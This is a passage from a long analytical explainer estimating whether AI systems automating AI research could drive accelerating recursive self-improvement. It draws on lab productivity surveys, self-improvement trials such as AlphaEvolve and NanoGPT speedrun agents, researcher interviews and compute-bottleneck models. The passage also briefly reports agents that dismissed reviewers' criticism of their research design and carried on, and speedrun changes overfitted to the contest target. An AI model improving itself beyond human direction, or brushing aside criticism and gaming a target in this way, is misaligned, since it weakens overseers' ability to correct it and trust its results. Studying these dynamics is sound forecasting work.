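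The 1.6-fold row accounts for research depending on more than researchers' work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' pay. If a third of research effort comes from people and AI makes them four times as productive, total effort is multiplied by the cube root of four, or about 1.6. This seems a fairer reading of the fourfold claim, and it still puts the loop far below the threshold.

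The result in the tenfold column also depends on when efficiency began rising that fast. If it was already doing so before 2025, when AI gave researchers little help, it should be compared with a tripling of effort. If it reached that pace only recently, the growth in effort should also include AI's contribution. A fourfold uplift from AI within about a year, on top of a tripling of staff and chips, would mean that effort had grown twelvefold. That would make r 0.93 and raise the threshold to 17 per cent, so the estimate of 9 per cent would again fall short.

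That calculation also has a weakness. The ratio of growth rates equals r only when growth is steady, and a sudden rise in effort takes time to affect efficiency. Ho thinks progress may have sped up in recent years but isn't sure.

The best argument that the loop is stronger than it looks is that 9 per cent is an average. Suppose AI multiplied research effort by 1.5 over the first ten points and by 2.7 over the last six. The total would still be a fourfold rise, but each of the last six points would add 16 per cent, just above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

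They also describe a way to estimate the missing term without relying on self-reported productivity. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, the share spent on running AI workers should match how much those workers contribute. Older studies imply that one extra index point is equivalent to roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. Multiplying that by the AI share of research spending gives the extra research effort per point.

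For each point to add 15 per cent, AI workers would have to account for about half of all research spending at the top of that range, and all of it at the bottom. If they accounted for a tenth, each point would add only 1.5 to 3 per cent. No company publishes AI workers' share of its research spending.

### Why time saved overstates extra research

Most claims about AI and productivity come from asking people how much faster they work. METR (2026) also asked about the value of that work, surveying 349 researchers, engineers, academics and managers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made their tasks three times as fast. The median estimates for value were lower, with work becoming 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording.

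The gap arises partly because people take on different work when AI makes some tasks much faster. For example, a researcher's main work might once have filled a 40-hour week. With AI, it takes 30 hours, and she spends the other ten making interactive charts that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Everything she did that week would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she can truthfully report working three times as fast. But if the charts are worth a tenth as much as the main work, the value of her week has gone up by only 10 per cent.

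Speed can also understate the benefit when AI enables valuable work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. METR still expects speed to overstate value in most cases.

Even the answers about value may be too high. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the new survey. METR also looked at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the published work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts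 may have been more likely to reply.

A controlled trial would normally answer this question, but trials are getting harder to run. In METR's newer trial (2026), some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. Others struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they did something else while the AI worked. METR concluded that its central estimate was probably a poor guide to the real effect.

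Respondents to the survey put the value of AI to their work at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. These rough figures imply a rise of 54 per cent in the first year and 25 per cent in the second. If they're right, AI's contribution is still growing but at a slower rate, which is hard to reconcile with a loop that is about to take off. But people in the middle of fast change are not very good at forecasting it, and few of these respondents build leading models.

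### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies that do build them report larger effects. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Even if productivity had risen eightfold, the loop would still be below the threshold with efficiency tripling each year, as the first row of the table above shows.

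The fourfold figure in the calculation comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. Respondents estimated the effect on their output for the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should reduce the problem of extra tasks that take little effort. These were still self-reports, and Anthropic believes the true effect was somewhat lower.

Speeding up coding also makes other work the bottleneck. If writing code takes 40 per cent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 64 per cent as long as before, so it goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic's staff already find it hard to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

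How far the loop can go depends largely on whether AI can choose what to work on. Claude Mythos Preview did better than Anthropic's researchers 64 per cent of the time at moments when the researchers had gone wrong. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude may therefore be useful for a second opinion when a project is in trouble, but a laboratory that let it make every decision would probably do worse.

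Claude is much stronger when somebody else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns against expecting similar speed-ups in real training, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

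Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure measures an input, and it is hard to interpret without the starting share. The share could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent, which would barely affect research, or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, which would have transformed it. The growth does suggest that OpenAI finds the work valuable, since it could have used those chips for experiments instead. The technology news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI researchers' average daily use of AI output more than doubled with GPT-5.6, compared with the peak under GPT-5.5. Experiments and code submissions per researcher also rose.

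Figures that measure results are rarer and smaller. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, helped make itself cheaper to run. Sol rewrote the low-level code that runs on the chips, which helped cut the cost of serving users by 20 per cent. It also ran hundreds of experiments on a small helper model that drafts text for the main model to check, which made text generation over 15 per cent more efficient. If the two gains are separate and multiply, the same chips can do about 1.4 times as much work, or half a doubling.

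This is real self-improvement, and OpenAI measured it rather than relying on people's impressions. But gains of this kind can run out. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that chip code already running at half its maximum possible efficiency can at most double in efficiency.

Repeated improvements to one part of a system also help the whole system less and less. If two necessary steps each use half the computing power, making one of them ten times as efficient makes the whole system 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that step used no computing power, the whole system would only be twice as efficient. The loop could therefore accelerate for a while as AI improves the parts it is good at, then slow down as the other parts limit further gains.

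In July 2026, before it released GPT-6, OpenAI judged that no GPT-5.6 model reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework.

### Forecasts, and the data that would improve them

In a small study published in August, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 people with experience in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions, whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. They defined tripling as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

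The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Both groups thought that a surge in chip supply was unlikely and that improvements made after the main training run were the most likely source of acceleration.

If AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters would raise their estimate of the chance of a tripling to 18 per cent, and the experts would raise theirs only from 20 to 20.5 per cent. Neither group's estimate would change much if AI beat people at day-long research tasks, which many of them already expected by 2027. The experts put the chance of a tripling above 50 per cent only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters doubted that a tripling would happen even then.

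METR calls these results suggestive at best, because the groups were tiny and some individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The results are also more than a year old. If METR's time horizons kept growing at their current pace, they would reach a working month in nine or ten months. But that applies only to tasks with checkable answers, which is an easier test than the one the forecasters considered.

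Cunningham and colleagues also cite Jack Clark, a co-author of Anthropic's report, who in May 2026 estimated a 60 per cent chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. But full automation would not guarantee acceleration.

Better forecasts would need numbers that only the laboratories have. Cunningham and colleagues list many that the laboratories could publish without revealing technical secrets. The most useful would fill the gaps in Cunningham and colleagues' own calculation.

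| What laboratories could publish | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Whether efficiency is tripling each year or rising tenfold |
| Research spending, split between staff, data, experiments and running AI workers | How fast research effort is growing, and how much of it comes from AI |
| Results of trials that give research teams more or less capable models at random | How much research effort one index point adds |
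| The share of technical advances that AI produced | Whether the other estimates are plausible |
| Managers' estimates of progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both | How soon a shortage of chips would weaken the loop |

When companies have to rely on surveys, METR advises them to ask about value instead of speed, and to question managers or people who study productivity, who may judge more soberly than the users. METR would also like to survey the same people repeatedly to compare their predictions with what they later report.

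The randomised trial would be the most informative because its result could be used directly in the formula. It should also be easier to run than METR's, since nobody would have to work without AI. A one-point difference between models would be hard to detect, but a company could detect a five-point difference with a modest number of teams, and five points would be enough to double research effort at the 15 per cent threshold.

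## Compare the estimate with trials of self-improving systems

In a loop above the threshold, each round of improvement makes the next more productive. Trials of self-improving AI should show whether this happens, but most let only part of the system change.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI agent's world into a model, an environment and a "harness", which is the software around the model, such as its tools, memory and instructions. The paper uses "improver" for whatever proposes, tests and selects the changes. An improver can produce better and better agents without getting better at improving them. For AI to accelerate its own progress, the improver has to get better too.

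### Agents that rewrite code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It builds a branching archive of agents and chooses which ones to keep by their scores on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). An agent that gets better at coding may also get better at rewriting itself, so this design comes closer than most to a system that gets better at improving itself. But the language model inside the agent and some parts of the search stay the same.

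Weco's AIDE2 (2026) uses a related design. It changes an automated experimenter's tools and instructions, tests each change on separate benchmarks and keeps the changes that score better. The separate benchmarks help filter out changes that work only on the tasks used to find them.

Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) carries out more of the self-improvement loop. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to programs and tests the results automatically. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites Google's report that AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's own training code 23 per cent faster. A better scheduling rule also recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing power.

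Faster training code helps to build the next Gemini, so this is a self-improvement loop, but a weak one. If that piece of code used 5 per cent of training time, the speedup would shorten training by about 1 per cent. Google would need about a hundred gains as large as the one from scheduling to double its effective computing power. The figures also cover only one round, so they can't show whether a Gemini trained with the faster code found bigger savings.

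### Agents that tune a small training run

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model. The agent had one H100 chip and about five minutes for each training run. Over two days it tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 per cent. Karpathy had tuned the same code by hand without finding these 20 or so changes.

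About 97 per cent of the agent's ideas failed. This hardly mattered because each attempt took five minutes on one chip, but so many failures would be far too expensive if each attempt took a week on thousands of chips. The model being trained was also far too small to do research, so none of the gains improved the agent. If the agent had cut training time by another 11 per cent every two days, training would have been twice as fast after 12 days. Later trials suggest that the same agent working on the same code would have made smaller gains each time.

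Several of those trials use the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from 45 minutes to less than two. METR used the contest to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI agent would make more progress than human researchers and above which it would make less.

METR estimated that each 1 per cent increase in training speed takes people about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500. It then gave agents up to $10,000 each, 32 H100 chips and five days. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent, giving horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. People would have matched Opus 4.8's improvement for less than $4,000.

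These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. The horizon for Opus would fall to $120 if people needed only $1,000 for each 1 per cent, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The contest's maintainer would have rejected changes accounting for roughly 40 per cent of Opus's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, mostly because they were tuned too closely to the contest's exact target.

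One of METR's findings gives some support to predictions of acceleration. As training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, each 1 per cent improvement took about the same human effort. In Jones's equation, β was close to zero over this range, meaning that research barely got harder. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

Another version of the contest counts training steps instead of minutes, and allows changes only to the optimiser (the method that adjusts the model's weights) and a few related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using 14,000 hours of chip time. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

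In a later series, agents without internet access started from 3,290 steps and tried to approach a human record of 2,600. The table uses results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers 153 runs by 18 models.

| Model | Share of the gap closed in the first day | Share closed by the end | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
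| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |

Fable 5 made as much progress on the first day as in the next seven or eight days, so its gains shrank while the model stayed the same. Replacing the model helped a great deal. On the first day, Opus 5 closed more than twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8. Fable 5's large final lead over Opus 5 is partly due to its much longer run, since the two were fairly close after a day. Prime Intellect found that no model produced a fundamentally new method.

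### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

Bigger training runs need better judgement, because trying 700 changes on them would take too much compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models' judgement in October 2026 with eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets their results but never writes the code. A second agent, always Opus 4.8, runs the experiments. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 and 120 hours of elapsed time.

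Twenty-four experts did the same job under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task served as the baseline. A model scores 2 if it reaches a result in half the computing time the expert needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including their pay.

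The best models' efficiency in reaching a good result doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. But the quality of their final results, measured against the experts', doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Breaking a plateau would probably depend more on going beyond a good result than on reaching one quickly.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' chosen solutions for originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' solutions. Of the experts' solutions, 20 per cent were tuned versions of known recipes, 72 per cent combined known parts and 8 per cent modified a known part. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anybody to invent much, so the result is weak evidence that models can't.

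The test also favors models in other ways. Every task came with a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times. However, the experts had known the rule, and the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than experts at telling real gains from noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

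Leading agents did much worse when they had to decide how to approach an open question. In a study dated August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, one on the personas of language models and the other on detecting when data have changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for chips. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers out of 6, as if reviewing for a major conference. One scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

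The agents did all the engineering without help, which most of the researchers' collaborators had not expected, but they failed at deciding how to use that ability. One planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small experiments that could not have shown whether those aims were feasible, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents added caveats and carried on. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all of the same failures.

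Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Still, the agents' reviewing tools mostly agreed with the human criticisms.

The two studies' results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the models. Opus 4.8 was tested in both, and it was good at choosing experiments for a set problem but bad at open-ended research. Its TasteVal score was 0.84, close to the best experts. Later models could still overturn the August result. Opus 5.5 is 2.7 times as efficient as Opus 4.8 on TasteVal, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Opus 5 and Fable 5. But METR found no useful AI-designed evaluations in November, which suggests that the weakness remained then.

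### What better experiments would add to the loop

Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, in which each point on the capability index must add about 15 per cent to research effort for the loop to sustain itself. That calculation left out the choice of experiments. On TasteVal since December 2025, each extra point has made computing power for experiments go about 15 per cent further. The total effect of a point is then roughly:

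extra research effort = share of spending on experiments × 15% + share spent on AI workers × gain per AI worker

Suppose the gain per AI worker is 20 per cent, within the range that older studies imply, and a fully automated laboratory spends 40 per cent of its budget on experiments and the rest on AI workers. Each point then adds 6 per cent through experiments and 12 per cent through AI workers. The total of 18 per cent is above the threshold. If a third of the budget still goes to people and experiments keep their 40 per cent, only 27 per cent is left for AI workers. Each point then adds about 11 per cent, which is below the threshold.

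This makes the September estimate look low for a fully automated laboratory, but it is much weaker evidence about today's laboratories. It also relies on the assumptions that judgement improves as fast on huge training runs as on a single chip, and that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at choosing experiments. The August study gives some reason to doubt the second. Jaffe and Sherburn call their results naive extrapolations. In a separate forecasting model, their trend raises the estimated chance that better judgement alone would cause a singularity from 51 to 88 per cent, and brings the median date for superintelligence forward from mid-2030 to late 2028.

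### The case for fading gains

Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples. It works quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. People are slower and can reach everything. In their model, the share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is:

improvements left = s × e^(−hx − ay) + (1 − s) × e^(−hx)

Here s is the share within the agent's reach, x and y are the amounts spent on people and agents, and e is about 2.718. h and a set how fast people and agents, respectively, find improvements. The last term doesn't contain y, so spending more on agents can't reduce it.

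In a made-up example, a training method has 100 possible improvements, and agents can find only 40 of them. For each million dollars spent on their work, people find 10 per cent of all the improvements that remain, and agents find half of what remains of those 40.

| Spending | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10 | 20 |
| $2 million | 19 | 30 |
| $4 million | 34 | 38 |
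| $5 million | 41 | 39 |
| $10 million | 65 | 40 |

In this example, people overtake agents at an expenditure horizon between $4 million and $5 million. The best way to spend $10 million is to put $1.9 million into agents and then switch to people. This yields 70 improvements, compared with 65 from people alone. The agents provide a one-off gain, after which people still find 10 per cent of the remaining improvements with each million spent.

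Running an agent twice therefore doesn't give twice the benefit. In spring 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that an agent contributed the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to a well-studied problem, after which progress needed a better model or harness. A more capable model produces another jump. If companies release models often enough, the jumps will look like a smooth curve.

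The loop can sustain itself in this model if there are enough improvements just above the agent's current reach. Suppose a new AI reaches 10 cm higher than the last, and each improvement it finds lets the next AI reach another 1 cm. If those 10 cm contain 12 improvements, the next step is 12 cm. If improvements are equally dense further up, the step after that is 14.4 cm, and progress accelerates. If the first 10 cm contain only 8 improvements, the next steps shrink to 8 cm and then 6.4 cm, and the total gain, including the first 10 cm, never exceeds 50 cm.

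A plateau would be a gap in difficulty between the improvements already made and the next ones available. Agents that can't make the harder improvements would make no progress, however many there are, and people would have to make the first few for them.

The model fits the speedrun results fairly well, since gains fade during a run and recover when a new AI model takes over. But gains fade more slowly with newer AI models. In METR's trial, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 stopped early, while newer models kept finding improvements after thousands of dollars of spending. On TasteVal, 21 per cent of GPT-5's runs improved their solution after the first 30 hours of computing, compared with 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's. The model also uses a fixed tree, although a new discovery often makes others possible.

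Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects fading for reasons more to do with how companies build models. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that AI will become central to AI development, but that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential. He argues that agents can lower a single error score, but the best researchers get many ideas to work together without making something else worse. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance.

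Lambert also doubts that anyone could use a huge number of agents well. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents and something from 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. AI managers could presumably think of more, though Lambert expects them to have the same problem before long. He adds that people would still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power, however good the agents were.

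These are sensible descriptions of where effort gets lost, but they don't show that enough is lost to keep the loop below its threshold. Lambert's argument is most convincing about inventions such as reasoning models, which came from a change of approach. He thinks AI will make the industry far better at refining existing approaches, but worries that this won't produce the next new approach.

Lambert draws on the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. Supporters point to patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900 and then declined. In Jones's equation, this means that β is well above zero, which most models of the loop already include. Patent counts can't show whether AI's extra research labour would outweigh the growing difficulty, because they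 come from a period when better inventions did not produce more inventors.

### Why a fixed model is a poor guide

Nearly all of these trials keep the model fixed while it improves something else, such as its tools. Gains should fade in such trials because the model's own ability eventually limits how much it can improve its tools. This would happen even if a loop that retrained the model could accelerate. Success with a fixed model is also weak evidence that such a loop would accelerate, because the retrained model might be no better at finding the next improvement.

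A fairer trial would give two generations of a model the same starting point and budget, and measure which one improves on that starting point more. Prime Intellect's comparison of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 comes close, and Opus 5 clearly achieved the larger improvement. But the comparison covers only half of the loop, because it doesn't show how much Opus 4.8 contributed to building Opus 5, which also benefited from human researchers and new chips.

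The best evidence on the whole loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose evaluators had unusually deep access to Anthropic's records. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the conclusions. Capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

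This is the most direct challenge to the case for fading gains, because Anthropic does retrain its models. It still doesn't establish that the loop has crossed the threshold, because AI can also speed up research below that threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If repeated assessments showed the pace continuing to rise by more than the growth in staff and chips could explain, the case for self-sustaining acceleration would be much stronger.

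### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

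Most researchers at leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers know more about the newest systems, but they work where belief in the idea is common and investors reward it. Academics told the interviewers that scepticism was part of their culture, and one said that raising such scenarios could make a person look like a crackpot.

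Participants named computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. The August 2026 study largely supports their view, since its agents began with sensible hypotheses and then rejected them on poor evidence.

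Field and colleagues don't claim to have found a consensus. They interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, and those who agreed were probably more interested in the subject than most. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the change of pace that TasteVal dates to December. One company researcher thought AI able to handle 40-hour tasks might be five doublings away. By November 2026, METR's figure for the best public models was 27 hours, less than one doubling short of 40.

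## Check whether computing power stops the loop

AI companies need chips to run AI workers, test ideas and train new models. If AI takes over the research while the number of chips stays the same, ideas may become plentiful, but finding out which ones work will still require chips.

Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 200 experiments a week, but its human staff have time to design only 100. AI workers take over and design 100,000 a week. The laboratory now runs 200, so it learns twice as fast, while the other 99,800 wait. It can learn even faster by choosing the best experiments, making them smaller and stopping the hopeless ones early. Once it has made all those improvements, extra AI workers add nothing. Progress then slows, because each new discovery takes more experiments than the last.

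Tom Davidson considers this the best objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, and he works through it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training of released models took the other 10 per cent. Even companies that can copy their rivals' ideas need to run their own experiments. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs.

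### A formula for the ceiling

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity production function. Davidson applies it to AI research:

research speed = [α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C is computing power and L is research labour. Both start at 1, so the speed does too. α (alpha) is the weight of computing power, and ρ (rho) is the substitution parameter. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with C still at 1 the speed can't exceed α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, that limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32.

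The table shows how much faster research goes with equal weights, fixed computing power and more labour.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Researchers at Epoch AI raised this form of the objection, using an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a ceiling between about 2 and 100.

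The ceiling also depends on the weights. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, the ceiling at a ρ of −0.2 falls from 32 to about 8. The higher weight may be closer to the truth, since a company that spends sensibly divides its budget roughly in proportion to the weights, and researchers' pay has been only about a third of the cost of developing models.

These differences determine how much extra labour can shorten a plateau. At the stalled laboratory, where the eleventh doubling of efficiency would take 16 years, 1,000 times the labour cut the wait to two and a half months. But that example assumed the laboratory could run all the experiments it needed. If experiments were limited, the same increase in labour would leave a wait of about a year and a half with a ρ of −0.2, more than four years with a ρ of −0.5, and eight years with a ρ of −1.

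Even a high ceiling would eventually produce another plateau. With a ceiling of 32, unlimited labour would cut the eleventh doubling to six months. Each later doubling would take 1.41 times as long as the one before, as it did when people did the research, because labour could no longer make up for the rising difficulty. After ten more doublings, algorithms would be about 1,000 times as efficient as at the first plateau, and the next doubling would again take 16 years.

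### How a shortage of chips changes the threshold

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) puts the same production function into Jones's equation, where λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. It uses the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ) and is below 1 whenever ρ is negative. If AI does the research with a fixed supply of chips, explosive growth requires the following condition.

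| Elasticity σ | Condition |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is larger than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ times the weight of labour is larger than β |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

In the top row, experiments are no constraint and r has to be above 1. In the middle row, speed has no ceiling, but r has to be above 2 if the weights are equal. Whitfill and Wu find the condition in the bottom row fairly implausible, because if it held, a fixed human staff could produce an explosion without AI.

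Forethought's central estimate of r, 1.2, already includes a reduction from 4 to 3 to account for a fixed supply of chips. With equal weights, the middle row implies a reduction from 4 to 2 instead. Forethought's two later adjustments, multiplying by 9/16 and subtracting 0.5, would then give an r of about 0.6. Whether computing power stops the loop therefore depends heavily on a quantity that nobody had tried to measure in AI companies until 2025.

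### What the companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying far more computing power per employee. A σ of 2.58 means that when wages double relative to the price of computing, companies use six times as much computing power per employee. A σ of zero means that amount doesn't change.

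They ran the calculation in two ways. One treats computing power as the input to research, and the other uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. Those models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing got cheaper. The table gives the estimates of σ.

| Data used | Computing power as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
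|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Another way of pricing computing power | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two main estimates support opposite conclusions. If the true value is 2.58, AI labour can replace computing power and the objection fails. The other estimate, −0.10, is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments.

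Whitfill and Wu don't think they can tell from their data which of the two calculations is right. The one based on computing power uses better data. But if it were correct, allowing for the size of the leading models shouldn't have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely. They also had data from only four companies, guessed many of the wages, and treated all researchers as equally good.

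Whitfill and Wu's biggest guess is about how much computing power companies used for research. They took a ratio from one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing at a third of its spending on training, and applied it to every company in every year. In the other estimate for OpenAI in 2024, experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training runs. A ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year wouldn't affect σ, but one that changed over time would. The assumption also makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second calculation is meant to measure the effect of an input that never varies in the data. Whitfill and Wu admit that this estimate could be badly wrong.

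They describe the checks in the table as giving qualitatively similar results, but that description fits the last row less well. Its elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling, though a very high one, at about 325 times the current speed with equal weights.

Later work hasn't produced a better estimate. In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the pair's findings inconclusive. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that computing power, not labour, limits algorithmic progress. They point out that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, so their forecast can't be evidence against one.

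*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes a σ of 0.61 (range 0 to 0.83) from an economic model of AI automation. Progress accelerates in 49 per cent of the resulting simulations. But this σ describes how well one research task can replace another, and the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training. Including them would probably lower the 49 per cent.

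Tadepalli includes the chips that run the AI workers, and a limited supply of them can stop the loop on its own. If AI learns to do more kinds of research without becoming more efficient to run, a company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and its total supply of AI labour doesn't grow. In 80 per cent of the simulations, AI's efficiency was a tighter limit than the range of tasks it could do.

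### Reasons to expect a high ceiling

Davidson first replies that the economic estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion could multiply labour by thousands. In the formula with equal weights, doubling the labour speeds up research 1.41 times if ρ is 0, 1.40 times if it is −0.2 and 1.33 times if it is −1. Ordinary measurement error could therefore hide the difference between a ceiling of 2 (ρ = −1) and no ceiling (ρ = 0). This is a good reason to distrust the estimates that imply a low ceiling, but it doesn't show that the true ceiling is high.

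The estimates also tend to rise when economists study longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Davidson suggests that AI researchers who think very fast could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if they have to run experiments to test the new way of working.

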